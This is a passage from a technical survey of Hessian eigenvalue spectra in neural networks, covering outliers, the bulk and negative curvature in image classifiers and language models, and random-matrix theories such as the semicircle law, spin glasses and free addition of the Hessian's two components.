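A gap rule that returns 2 or 3 outliers regardless of the number of classes has probably not found a real break in the spectrum. Suppose that the eigenvalues fall off smoothly, with the $i$-th largest equal to $1/i$. The widest gap is then the first, between 1 and 1/2. Yet a histogram of a million such eigenvalues would look just like a bulk with outliers, because all but about 100 would lie within 0.01 of zero and the rest would be scattered thinly up to 1. Better evidence for a distinct group of outliers is that its size follows the number of classes when someone changes that number, as it mostly does in the table.

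### Image classifiers with millions of parameters

Papyan found the same pattern in VGG11, a classifier with 28 million parameters, on several standard image datasets. The spectra had a large concentration at zero, a continuous bulk around it, and about $C$ outliers, where $C$ is the number of classes. His main plots alone can't establish the number of outliers, because he computed the top $C$ eigenvalues separately and drew them as individual points. But he also ran plain Lanczos on another classifier, ResNet18, and the outliers it found matched the separately computed ones.

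He then measured the two parts of the Hessian for a VGG11 trained on MNIST. The outliers appeared at about the same positions in the spectrum of $G$ and were missing from that of $R$. Most of the bulk came from $R$, whose spectrum was almost perfectly symmetric around zero. (Whether that bulk follows the semicircle or another named law is a separate matter.)

One can also compute the Hessian at the same trained weights but average the loss over test images. Papyan found a bulk and outliers in this test Hessian as well, but its eigenvalues differed clearly in magnitude from those of the training Hessian. The bounds for cross-entropy suggest that the test Hessian should be larger, since the network is less often confident and correct on new images. On training images, the bulk of $G$ was much smaller than that of $R$, and the upper tail of the Hessian's bulk came from $R$. On test images, the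 bulks of $G$ and $R$ were comparable, and the upper tail came from $G$. Two published spectra of the same network can therefore differ solely because they were computed on different examples.

Ghorbani and colleagues measured the Hessian spectra of VGG networks and several ResNets, which are classifiers with connections that let a layer's input skip past it. Their smallest network, a ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10, had 460,000 parameters, and the others had at least 10 million. Some of these were trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Through most of training, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero.

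The outliers depended heavily on batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network by their mean and spread within each minibatch. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the $C$-th largest can be compared across networks whose overall scale differs. It is large if $C-1$ outliers stand far above the other eigenvalues. For ResNet-32, this ratio was much higher throughout training without batch normalisation than with it. Removing batch normalisation from a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, or adding it to a VGG network on CIFAR-10, showed the same difference.

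Papyan's VGG11 used batch normalisation and still had visible outliers, so Ghorbani and colleagues' description of the technique as pushing outliers back into the bulk seems too strong as a general rule. Details of the technique may explain some of the difference between the two results. When Ghorbani and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 with means and spreads from the full dataset instead of each minibatch, strong outliers came back but the largest eigenvalue stayed about the same, so how far that eigenvalue stands out from the others can't be judged from its size alone.

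When Ghorbani and colleagues removed the shortcuts from ResNet-32, all the eigenvalues moved towards zero. This was surprising because other researchers had proposed, based on two-dimensional pictures of the loss, that shortcuts make it smoother.

The bulk matters even though its eigenvalues are close to zero. In a trained ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, a small interval around zero accounted for almost half of the sum of all absolute eigenvalues, because it contained hundreds of thousands of tiny values.

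### From the first step to the last

Much of the concentration near zero exists before training starts. In a network with about 5,000 parameters, Sagun and colleagues found almost all eigenvalues at or near zero at the random starting point. The starting spectrum also depends on the data. It looked very different when they replaced MNIST digits with random patterns in their 2016 experiments. Training then moved more eigenvalues towards zero.

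Large networks also start with strong negative curvature but lose it quickly. Ghorbani and colleagues found that large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum of a ResNet-32 at the start of training and had disappeared after 400 steps, less than 1% of the run. The overall shape then stabilised. They saw the same on ImageNet.

The balance between $G$ and $R$ can shift even while the spectrum's shape stays stable. Papyan tracked both matrices as he trained VGG11 on CIFAR-10 with training sets of different sizes. $G$ grew until about the time the training error began to fall more slowly, then shrank until it was negligible next to $R$. Since the outliers come from $G$, they should become harder to distinguish from the bulk late in such a run, so the timing of the measurement matters.

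The learning rate also changes the spectrum, though not always in the same direction. When Ghorbani and colleagues lowered the rate at step 40,000 in ResNet-32, the large eigenvalues shrank substantially, and the density fell everywhere except in a tiny interval around zero. The change persisted, and it was the opposite of what some researchers had proposed, which was that lower learning rates lead to sharper minima. In a language model, however, Meterez and colleagues saw signs that curvature grew as the learning rate decayed. The two experiments differ in network, data and optimiser, so they don't isolate the cause of the different results.

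### Negative eigenvalues

Some negative eigenvalues remain even after very long training, so the network hasn't strictly reached a local minimum. In the four MNIST networks that Sagun and colleagues trained well after the loss stopped falling noticeably, the most negative eigenvalues were of order $10^{-5}$ and the largest positive ones of order $10^{-2}$. Papyan sometimes found negative eigenvalues in VGG11 after hundreds of passes through the data. The starting learning rate had been chosen from 100 candidates and was cut twice during training, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation.

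Negative eigenvalues come only from $R$, so Sagun and colleagues took their small size as a sign that all of $R$ is small, unless its positive eigenvalues are much larger than its negative ones. Papyan found that the spectrum of $R$ is nearly symmetric, which rules out that exception, at least for his network. He also found that $R$ makes up most of the bulk. These results are compatible because $R$ can be tiny compared with the outliers and still be larger than everything else near zero.

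On harder data the negative side is no longer small. For a ResNet-18 at the end of training on ImageNet, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the absolute values of the eigenvalues summed to 0.434 on the negative side and 0.449 on the positive side, in their units. The sums of squares, which give large eigenvalues more weight, were 0.025 on the negative side and 0.036 on the positive side. On CIFAR-10 the sums of squares were 0.025 and 0.179, so the positive side clearly dominated. Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that the earlier results reflect tiny datasets, on which a network can reach zero classification loss. Even a much larger model than theirs wouldn't reach zero loss on ImageNet. Their explanation is plausible, since $R$ depends on the remaining errors.

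In *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019) trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with 3.3 million parameters, on MNIST and computed the most positive and most negative eigenvalues, along with their eigenvectors. The negative eigenvalues were much smaller in magnitude. The largest positive eigenvalues stabilised during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, while the behaviour of the most negative one depended on the dataset.

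The directions of negative curvature also change faster than the sharpest direction. Alain and colleagues measured the curvature over the first 10,000 steps along three fixed directions, the top eigenvectors at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. The curvature along each one followed the top eigenvalue, so the sharpest direction stayed roughly the same. But the curvature along the most negative eigenvector from step 2,500 was positive at many other steps.

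A single eigenvalue also predicts the loss less accurately in these directions. In one experiment, the weights were moved along one eigenvector at a time, by a learning rate times the gradient's component in that direction. The quadratic approximation remained acceptable up to a learning rate of 1 along the top eigenvector, but failed soon after 0.05 along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue. The steps in actual training were still small enough to stay in the accurate range.

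They then searched for the learning rate that lowered the loss most in each direction. This rate was about $1/\lambda$ for a positive eigenvalue $\lambda$, as the quadratic formula predicts, but had no clear relation to the eigenvalue in negative directions. The largest single improvements were in negative directions and remained available throughout training, which suggests that the optimiser wasn't using them. The positive directions still offered more total improvement because there were many more of them. These results come from one architecture and one optimiser, and they exclude the more than 99.99% of eigenvalues that were too close to zero for the method to find.

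### The head and tail of a language model's spectrum

A language model is a classifier in which every token in the vocabulary is a class. If the number of outliers tracks the number of classes, its Hessian should have thousands of outliers. Meterez and colleagues could check this with their deep Lanczos runs on a model with a vocabulary of $V = 8{,}192$ tokens and 150 million parameters, or 168 million including the embedding and output layers. They trained it with Adam, using minibatches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences.

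The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ were sorted from largest to smallest and plotted against their rank $i$ on log-log axes. For minibatches of 1 and 64, the curve had a head and then a tail, which met near $i = V$. The head's eigenvectors lay mostly in the unembedding layer, the model's last layer, which computes one logit for each token. The tail's eigenvectors were spread over all types of layer, roughly in proportion to each type's parameter count.

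The split disappeared with minibatches of 1,024. The paper attributes this to Adam, whose preconditioner rescales each parameter by the typical size of its recent gradients. It reports measurements of the Hessian and $G$ before and after this rescaling, and proposes that Adam can cancel the head's curvature completely when minibatches are large, but only partly when they are small. That explanation concerns the rescaled spectrum, so it doesn't imply that large minibatches remove the head from the raw Hessian.

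The tail was close to a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-s}$, with a fitted exponent $s$ of about 0.96 for $G$ and 0.65 for the Hessian. From rank 100,000 to rank 10 million, the eigenvalues fall by a factor of about 83 in $G$ but only 20 in the Hessian. The exponents didn't depend on the minibatch size or on Adam's rescaling, which only shifted the tail up or down by a constant factor. The match was especially good for $G$. The spectra changed little between the middle and the end of training.

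These exponents determine how much the small eigenvalues contribute to the total curvature. If $s$ were 1, the ranks from 1,000 to 10,000 would contribute as much to the sum of the eigenvalues as the ranks from 10,000 to 100,000. With $s = 0.65$, each tenfold range of ranks contributes more than twice as much as the one before. As long as the power law continues, the smaller eigenvalues therefore add up to more than the larger ones, which fits Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that nearly half of the curvature in ResNet-32 comes from eigenvalues around zero.

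How far the power law continues is unknown, because ranks up to 10 million cover about 6% of this model's eigenvalues and the rest are too small for even 1,200 Lanczos steps to resolve well. The exponent for the full Hessian is less certain than the one for $G$ because its error bands are wider. Meterez and colleagues tested one model size, one architecture and one optimiser, so their results don't show whether larger models have the same exponents.

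Their Hessians also had negative eigenvalues. After Adam's rescaling, these were as large in magnitude as the positive ones for minibatches of 64 and much larger for minibatches of 1,024. The corresponding eigenvectors lay almost entirely in one type of layer, the first half of the model's feed-forward blocks. The authors suspect that the cause is units that are almost never active. Such a unit has gradients near zero, so Adam divides by a tiny number and inflates any curvature there. If so, these extreme values come largely from the preconditioner and shouldn't be compared with the negative eigenvalues of an image classifier's raw Hessian.

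### Power laws in other networks

Others had reported power laws before. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) showed that the eigenvalues of trained networks fall close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. It describes the density as proportional to $\lambda^{-\beta}$, which is the same law in another form. If $\lambda_i \propto i^{-s}$, the number of eigenvalues above $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/s}$, and differentiating gives

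$$\beta = 1 + \frac1s,\qquad s = \frac{1}{\beta-1}.$$

The exponents of Meterez and colleagues therefore correspond to $\beta \approx 2.04$ for $G$ and 2.54 for the Hessian. The value for the language model's Hessian falls between Papyan's two fits to the tail of $R$ in VGG11, which gave $\beta = 2.7$ and 2.2. This is weak evidence for a common exponent, since both of Papyan's values come from the same network.

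According to Granziol and Juarev, Tang and colleagues (2025) found power laws in convolutional networks and language models, and could use them to predict how well a network does on new data. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters.

These results can be consistent with separate outliers, even though a single power law has no break. With ten classes, a break after the tenth eigenvalue affects only the first few points of a plot that may contain thousands, and a straight line can fit the rest very well. With a vocabulary of 8,192, the break is in the middle of the plot and is easy to see.

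### Models with 70 to 120 billion parameters

The largest models have the least detailed spectra. For their ten-step run on OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model, Granziol and Juarev used 64-token sequences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A set of extremely large negative eigenvalues stood out in the spectrum. They take this as a sign that the model hasn't memorised the text, and suggest a link to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up.

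That reading goes well beyond the measurement. The authors acknowledge that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the model trained on or how, and they call the plot "only indicative". A model isn't at a minimum of the loss on text that it was never optimised for, and its errors there keep $R$ large. Short sequences probably add to these errors, because they give the model little context to predict from. One would expect negative eigenvalues in such a case, regardless of the model's tendency to hallucinate.

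Numerical error is a second concern. The authors used a finite-difference step size of $10^{-4}$, which had worked on the much smaller Pythia-160M, but the 120-billion-parameter run took too much compute to repeat with other settings. In checks on smaller models, using 30 times as much text barely changed the spectrum of Pythia-160M, and the spectrum of Pythia-1.4B was fairly consistent for step sizes from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$. They suggest that global curvature becomes more stable as models grow, though two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

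Granziol's earlier run on a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had the same low resolution. Such runs show that very large models have eigenvalues far from zero, at least on some text. They can't show whether the spectrum has a head that ends at a rank near the vocabulary size, or whether the remaining eigenvalues follow a power law.

### What is common and what varies

In measurements with enough resolution to tell, most eigenvalues are tiny compared with the largest, and the large positive ones come mainly from $G$. This holds for networks that differ in size by a factor of more than 100,000. The number of large eigenvalues tends to follow the number of classes, in problems ranging from two clouds of points to a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. How far these eigenvalues lie from the rest depends on the type of unit, batch normalisation and the optimiser, and some networks have no clear gap.

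The negative side varies most, and it seems to be larger when the remaining errors are larger. It is very small on MNIST, where networks can fit the training data almost perfectly. On ImageNet, where they can't, it nearly matches the positive side, and it is very large for a language model on text that may be unlike its training data. This pattern is what one would expect if $R$ produces the negative eigenvalues and the errors determine the size of $R$. It is only suggestive, though, because none of these experiments changed the remaining error while holding the network and the data fixed.

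## Why was a semicircle expected in neural networks?

Theorists applied the semicircle law to networks before most of these measurements were made, to explain why gradient descent, which only moves downhill, seldom gets stuck in a local minimum with a high loss. They first replaced the loss with a random function of many variables, whose Hessian has a semicircular spectrum that shifts as the function's value changes. A later argument kept the split $H = G + R$ and modelled each part as a random matrix.

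### The curvature of a random function

A Gaussian random function is one whose values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. One can picture it as a sum of many waves with random heights and positions. The second derivative of $\sin kx$ is $-k^2 \sin kx$, so a wave curves upward in its troughs and downward at its crests, and the sum tends to do the same. If the function's statistics are the same in every direction, an unusually low value adds the same upward curvature in every direction. In the Hessian, this adds the same number to every diagonal entry, which shifts all the eigenvalues by that number without changing the spectrum's shape.

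Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, calculated the Hessian spectrum at critical points of Gaussian random functions of $N$ variables. The functions have mean zero, and their values at points $x$ and $y$ have covariance $N f(|x-y|^2/2N)$, where $f$ is smooth. For large $N$, the spectral density at critical points where the function equals $Nu$ is a semicircle that extends $2\sqrt{f''(0)}$ on either side of its centre. The centre moves right as $u$ falls. For $f(s) = e^{-s}$, the centre is at $-u$ and the edges are at $-u \pm 2$.

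The position of the semicircle determines the type of critical point. At $u = 0$, half of the eigenvalues are negative, so the point is a saddle with very many directions of descent. The share of negative eigenvalues falls to about 20% at $u = -1$ and 1.9% at $u = -1.8$. Below $u = -2$ the whole semicircle lies above zero, and the typical critical point is a minimum. An optimiser that can escape from saddles should therefore end up at a low value.

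Without the shift, there would be almost no minima. If the signs of the eigenvalues were independent coin flips, all $N$ would be positive with probability $2^{-N}$. GOE eigenvalues repel one another, which makes this much less likely, with a probability of order $e^{-cN^2}$ for some constant $c$. Bray and Dean showed that moving the semicircle as a whole reduces the probability only by a factor of order $e^{-cN}$. Over a large enough region, a random function has exponentially many critical points, so it can still have many minima despite this factor.

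Their calculation also gives the share $\nu$ of negative eigenvalues just above the threshold value $u_c$, which is $-2$ in the example. Near its edge, the density of a semicircle grows as the square root of the distance from the edge. If the lower edge lies a small distance $s$ below zero, the area below zero is therefore proportional to $s^{3/2}$. Since $s$ grows in proportion to $u - u_c$,

$$\nu \approx \frac{4\sqrt2}{3\pi}\left|\frac{u-u_c}{u_c}\right|^{3/2}.$$

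At $u = -1.8$ this again gives 1.9%. However, other physicists had found in computer simulations of glasses that the share grows linearly with the energy, up to about 10%. Bray and Dean suggest that glasses may not resemble Gaussian functions, or that the simulations found a biased sample of critical points, whereas the formula counts all of them equally. The same bias could affect networks, because training passes near only a tiny selection of the critical points.

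### Spherical spin glasses

A spin glass is a model of a magnet whose atoms interact with random strengths. In the spherical version, the state is a vector $x$ of $N$ numbers whose squares add up to $N$, and the energy is a polynomial of degree $d$:

$$E(x) = \frac{1}{N^{(d-1)/2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_d=1}^{N} J_{i_1\dots i_d}\,x_{i_1}\cdots x_{i_d},$$

where the coefficients $J$ are independent standard normal numbers. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*, proved that the Hessian along the sphere, at a point with energy $Nu$, has exactly the distribution of

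$$W - d\,u\,I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $W$ is a GOE matrix whose off-diagonal entries have variance $d(d-1)/N$. The semicircle is centred at $-du$ and extends $2\sqrt{d(d-1)}$ to either side. Its lower edge is above zero when $u$ is below $-2\sqrt{(d-1)/d}$, which is about $-1.633$ for $d = 3$.

Above this threshold, the probability of finding even one critical point with a fixed number of negative eigenvalues falls as $e^{-cN^2}$. A narrow band below the threshold extends down to the lowest possible energy, about $-1.657$ for $d = 3$. The lowest layer of this band contains only minima, the next contains minima and saddles with one negative eigenvalue, and so on. For $d = 3$ and $N = 1000$, the formulas of Auffinger and colleagues give an average of about $10^{150}$ critical points but only about half a million minima, if one ignores factors that grow more slowly than exponentially.

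### Turning a network into a spin glass

In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) derived a spin glass from a network of rectifier units with a single output. The output of such a network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along it, provided that every unit on the path is active. With $d$ layers of weights, each term is a product of $d$ weights, as in the spin glass. To make the two match, the derivation needs six assumptions:

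1. Every path has its own independent Gaussian input. In a real network, all paths that start at the same input share its value.
2. Every path is active with the same probability, regardless of the inputs and the weights.
3. The network would work almost as well with a small set of distinct weights, used many times over.
4. These distinct weights are spread evenly, so that every ordered product of $d$ of them occurs equally often.
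5. The average squared weight is fixed, which puts the weights on a sphere.
6. The absolute value or maximum in the loss behaves like a coin flip that is independent of the output, so the loss becomes linear in the output.

Averaged over which paths are active, the loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the energy of a spin glass with $N$ variables, where $N$ is the $d$-th root of the number of paths.

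For example, a network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 20,100 weights and a million paths. Since $d = 3$, the spin glass has 100 variables, and the semicircle is predicted for the spectrum of a $99 \times 99$ matrix. The model also has a million independent random coefficients, while the network receives 100 numbers per example. The independence the GOE requires comes almost entirely from the assumption about inputs.

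The spin glass assumes a linear loss, so it models only $R$ in the split $H = G + R$. For any loss $\ell(f)$, the term in $G$ is $\ell''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top$, which is zero when the loss is linear. The spin glass therefore can't produce the outliers of a trained network, which come from $G$.

In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi (2016) observed that the training targets and the nonlinearity both disappear from the reduced loss, which is therefore the same whatever the network is supposed to learn. Choromanska and colleagues had acknowledged that their assumptions might be unrealistic, and in *Open Problem*, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015) asked whether others could drop some of them.

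Kawaguchi gave a partial answer, using only the assumption about active paths and a squared loss. The averaged network is then linear in its inputs, and under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of its loss is a global minimum. The proof uses no random matrices, so the absence of bad minima isn't evidence for a semicircle. Kawaguchi also showed that when a network has two or more hidden layers, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at some saddles. For example, the Hessian of the loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2w_3 - 1)^2$ is zero at the origin, but the loss falls along $(1,1,1)$ and rises in the opposite direction.

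Others extended the spin-glass model without removing its independence assumptions. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) linked residual networks, which have shortcut connections, to spin glasses that mix interactions of several degrees. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues replaced rectifier units with almost any other type by approximating the unit's response with straight pieces. This left the exponential growth rates of the numbers of critical points unchanged. They saw this as a strength, because the argument doesn't depend on a peculiarity of rectifiers, but also as a weakness, because the choice of unit can matter a great deal in practice.

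### Tests of the link between saddles and loss

In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) tested the random-function picture on small networks, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 images shrunk to $10 \times 10$ pixels. They searched for critical points with Newton's method, which divides each component of the gradient by the corresponding Hessian eigenvalue and so moves towards saddles as readily as towards minima. For MNIST, they started 100 searches from points along training runs, with noise added, and 100 from random weights.

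The critical points lay close to a curve along which the number of negative eigenvalues rose with the error. The spectra moved left as the error rose, as the theory predicts, although they had a tall peak at zero and weren't exactly semicircular. These results support the predicted shift more than the semicircular shape, because any spectrum that moves left as the error rises will gain negative eigenvalues.

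Choromanska and colleagues compared final losses instead. They trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on the same shrunken MNIST images. The final losses varied less among larger networks, and the final energies of simulated spin glasses also varied less as the spin glasses grew. For networks with up to 100 hidden units, they also computed the Hessian's eigenvalues at the end of training. After they set eigenvalues smaller than 0.001 in magnitude to zero, only about 1% were negative. To check the assumption about distinct weights, they restricted each weight to three possible values, and accuracy fell by less than 2.5%.

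The spin glass with $d = 2$ can't explain why the losses of these networks became more alike. The networks had one hidden layer and therefore two layers of weights, which corresponds to $d = 2$. Auffinger and colleagues point out that the critical points in this case are the eigenvectors of a GOE matrix, and there are only $2N$ of them. Only two are minima, and both have the lowest possible energy, so there is no band of many nearly equal minima.

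The argument about saddles may not need a GOE matrix either. An existing theorem about determinants covers many random matrices besides the GOE and can be used to count minima. In *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022) extended it to critical points with a vanishing share of negative eigenvalues. Under the theorem's conditions, such points are no more numerous than minima, to leading exponential order. The spin-glass picture of the landscape could therefore be roughly right even though its semicircle is wrong.

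### Adding two random matrices

Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, put $G$ back into the model. They used the squared loss, for which $L$ is half the average squared error, and made three assumptions about the Hessian at a critical point:

- $G$ follows the Marchenko-Pastur law with ratio $\alpha = p/n$, as it would if the entries of the gradients were independent. In suitable units, its average eigenvalue is 1.
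- $R$ is a Wigner matrix with $\sigma^2 = 2L$. The errors weight the second derivatives in $R$, and their average square is $2L$.
- $G$ and $R$ are freely independent, which for large matrices roughly means that the eigenvectors of one point in random directions relative to those of the other.

The last assumption is necessary because the eigenvalues of two matrices don't determine those of their sum. Two diagonal matrices with entries $(1,-1)$ add up to one with eigenvalues 2 and $-2$, but swapping the entries in one of them makes the sum zero. For large, freely independent matrices, the spectral densities of the two matrices do determine that of the sum, through a rule called free addition.

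To carry it out, start with the Stieltjes transform of a matrix, which is the average of $1/(z-\lambda)$ over its eigenvalues:

$$g(z) = \frac1p\sum_{i=1}^p \frac{1}{z-\lambda_i}.$$

Solving this for $z$ as a function of $g$ and subtracting $1/g$ gives the R-transform, written $r(g)$ below because $R$ already stands for the residual term. If all eigenvalues equal $c$, then $g = 1/(z-c)$, so $z = c + 1/g$ and $r(g) = c$. For a semicircle, $r(g) = \sigma^2 g$, and for the Marchenko-Pastur law with variance 1, $r(g) = 1/(1-\alpha g)$.

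R-transforms of freely independent matrices add, much as variances add for independent random numbers. Two semicircles with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ therefore combine into a semicircle with variance $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$. For $G + R$, the rule gives

$$z = \frac1g + 2Lg + \frac{1}{1-\alpha g},$$

and clearing the fractions turns this into a cubic equation:

$$2\alpha L\,g^3 - (2L + \alpha z)\,g^2 + (z+\alpha-1)\,g - 1 = 0.$$

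Where two of its three solutions are complex, the spectral density at $z$ is the absolute value of their imaginary part divided by $\pi$. Elsewhere the density is zero.

In 2022, Baskerville and colleagues checked the same cubic numerically, using a semicircle corresponding to $L = 0.25$. They added Wigner and sample covariance matrices of size $500 \times 500$ and combined the eigenvalues of 50 such sums in each histogram. The histograms matched the predicted curve, even though the matrix entries were uniform or gamma-distributed instead of Gaussian. They also proved that free addition works when two matrices are independent and the eigenvectors of one are spread evenly over all coordinates. But a network's $G$ and $R$ aren't independent, because both depend on the same weights and examples.

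### How the predicted spectrum changes with the loss

The spectrum of the sum has mean 1 and variance $\alpha + 2L$. At zero loss it follows the Marchenko-Pastur law, and as the loss rises, $R$ widens it in both directions. When the loss is large enough for $R$ to dominate, the spectrum is close to a semicircle centred at 1, and nearly half of the eigenvalues are negative. In the spin glass, by contrast, changing the loss moves the semicircle's centre without changing its width.

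If there are fewer parameters than examples, zero loss leaves a gap between zero and the smallest eigenvalue, and $R$ has to bridge it before any eigenvalue becomes negative. At the edges of the bulk, the derivative of $z$ with respect to $g$ is zero. Setting the lower edge to $z = 0$ gives the threshold loss

$$L_c = \frac{1}{16}\Big(1 - 20\alpha - 8\alpha^2 + (1+8\alpha)^{3/2}\Big).$$

| Parameters per example, $\alpha$ | Smallest eigenvalue at zero loss | Threshold loss $L_c$ |
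|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

When a network has more parameters than examples, the Marchenko-Pastur distribution has a spike at zero, and even a tiny loss spreads that spike almost evenly to both sides. With four parameters per example, the spike holds three quarters of the eigenvalues, so the model predicts that about 37.5% of all eigenvalues are negative at any small positive loss, though most of these would be very close to zero.

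Below $\alpha = 1$, the share of negative eigenvalues again follows a 3/2-power law:

$$\nu \propto (L - L_c)^{3/2}.$$

The lower edge of the spectrum moves below zero by an amount proportional to $L - L_c$, and the density near the edge grows as the square root of the distance from it, as it does for a semicircle. At $\alpha = 0.25$, about 0.2% of the eigenvalues are negative when the loss is 10% above the threshold $L_c$, and about eight times as many are negative when it is 40% above.

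Pennington and Bahri tested this law on networks with one hidden layer, trained to memorise random data. They found critical points at a range of losses, and the 3/2 power fitted well when the share of negative eigenvalues was small. The loss at the minima was close to $\tfrac12(1-\alpha)^2$, which they couldn't explain. The fit to the exponent is encouraging, but it can't establish that $R$ is a Wigner matrix, because any spectrum whose density has a square-root edge that crosses zero at a steady rate gives the same power.

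For some networks, $R$ is clearly not a Wigner matrix. One example is a network with one hidden layer of rectifier units and a single output, $f = \sum_j v_j \max(0, w_j\cdot x)$. Away from the points where a unit switches on or off, the only second derivatives of $f$ that can be non-zero are those with respect to $v_j$ and a weight into the same unit $j$. So $R$ splits into one block per hidden unit, and each block has at most two non-zero eigenvalues, of equal size and opposite sign. With 100 inputs and 25 hidden units, at most 50 of the 2,525 eigenvalues of $R$ are non-zero, whereas almost all the eigenvalues of a Wigner matrix of that size would be non-zero.

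Pennington and Bahri recognised that second derivatives have this kind of structure and derived a second version of their model for rectifier networks with one hidden layer. In that version, the spectrum of $R$ is still symmetric around zero but no longer a semicircle.

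## Does the measured bulk follow the semicircle law?

The bulk doesn't follow the semicircle law in the large image classifiers that researchers have tested. Its density is far too high near zero and falls off in a long tail, whereas a semicircle is nearly flat in the middle and ends at a sharp edge. The Marchenko-Pastur law doesn't fit $G$ either. But in small networks, the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues seem to match those of the GOE, and some predictions of random matrix theory may require little more than this match.

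### How the shapes differ

Measuring $R$ on its own is the most direct test, since Pennington and Bahri modelled it as a Wigner matrix. Papyan found that its spectrum in VGG11 is almost perfectly symmetric, which fits a semicircle, but its tail does not fit one. In his two power-law fits on test images, the density falls as $|\lambda|^{-2.7}$ or $|\lambda|^{-2.2}$, so a tenfold increase in $|\lambda|$ cuts it by a factor of about 500 or 160. A semicircle's density falls by only 13% over the tenfold increase from $0.1\sigma$ to $\sigma$.

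Granziol (2020), in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks*, compared the classical laws with the Hessian spectra of VGG-16 and PreResNet-110, a residual network. Both were trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Both spectra had a spike at zero, a lopsided bulk and outliers, some of them negative. Granziol also measured $R$ separately for VGG-16 and found a sharp peak at zero followed by a rapid decay. Unlike Papyan, he found outliers in $R$, though they were smaller than those of $G$. Papyan's network and Granziol's were trained on different data, which may explain the disagreement.

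VGG-16 has 15.3 million parameters, while 50,000 training images in 100 classes give $G$ a rank of at most about 5 million. With $\alpha \approx 3.1$, the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts that $G$ has a spike at zero holding two thirds of the eigenvalues, then a gap, then a bulk from about $0.6\sigma^2$ to $7.6\sigma^2$. Granziol found no gap, and most of the remaining eigenvalues were crowded next to zero. A smaller $\sigma$ would narrow the gap but also squeeze the whole bulk towards zero. The missing gap is weaker evidence against the law than the crowding, because a Lanczos run can miss a narrow gap when the outliers are large.

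Granziol compared these shapes by eye, without a goodness-of-fit statistic, but the network's finite size can't explain such large differences. By known convergence rates, the error of both laws is of order $p^{-1/4}$ for a network with $p$ parameters, or about 2% for ten million parameters.

### Why the assumptions fail

The semicircle law holds for spherical spin glasses, but *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) points out that non-Gaussian models, such as those of neural networks, have more complicated Hessians.

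One reason is that the Hessian's entries depend on one another. The Hessian of VGG-16 has about $1.2\times10^{14}$ distinct entries, but the training images contain only about 150 million pixel values. When entries are correlated, some of the walks that drop out of Wigner's moment proof can contribute, and the Catalan numbers no longer give the moments.

Unequal variances can also change the shape, even when all the entries are independent. Suppose a network has two equally large groups of parameters, the Hessian entries linking them are zero, and each group's block is a Wigner matrix. If one block has $\sigma = 1$ and the other $\sigma = 0.1$, the combined density is the average of a wide semicircle and a narrow one. It has a central peak with a tail on each side, and is about four times as high at zero as a single semicircle with the same variance. Real networks probably mix many more scales.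 When Granziol sampled rows from the Hessian of VGG-16, the distribution of the entries varied from row to row.

A further problem concerns how $G$ and $R$ combine. *Large-Dimensional Random Matrix Theory and Its Applications in Deep Learning* (2021) describes the split into two freely independent matrices as the most important step in the classical calculation. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019), in *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training*, proved that very wide networks behave differently. With a fixed number of examples, the product $GR$ tends to zero as the hidden layers grow, so each matrix acts only in directions that the other ignores. The non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian are then those of $G$ together with those of $R$, and

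$$\operatorname{Tr}(H^k) \approx \operatorname{Tr}(G^k) + \operatorname{Tr}(R^k).$$

This can give a very different spectrum from free addition. Take two matrices that each have half their eigenvalues equal to 1 and half equal to 0. If their product is zero, every eigenvalue of the sum is 1. If they are freely independent, the eigenvalues of the sum spread over the interval from 0 to 2 and are densest near both ends.

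Jacot and colleagues checked the result on a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 256 shrunken MNIST digits. The curvature from $R$ was small along the top 20 eigenvectors of $G$, and vice versa. However, their proof covers a regime in which training barely changes the network's gradients. With a different scaling of the output, the gradients change and $R$ becomes much larger relative to $G$. For that case, they describe only the first two moments, at the start of training.

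They also found that the spectrum of $R$ isn't symmetric in general. The sum of its eigenvalues can be positive or negative, depending on the type of unit. But in rectifier networks the output is piecewise linear in each single weight, so every diagonal entry of $R$ is zero, and so is the sum of the eigenvalues. (Batch normalisation can make the sum nonzero.) The symmetry that Papyan observed in a rectifier network is poor evidence for a Wigner matrix, since part of it follows from the architecture.

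### Exact spectra for one-layer models

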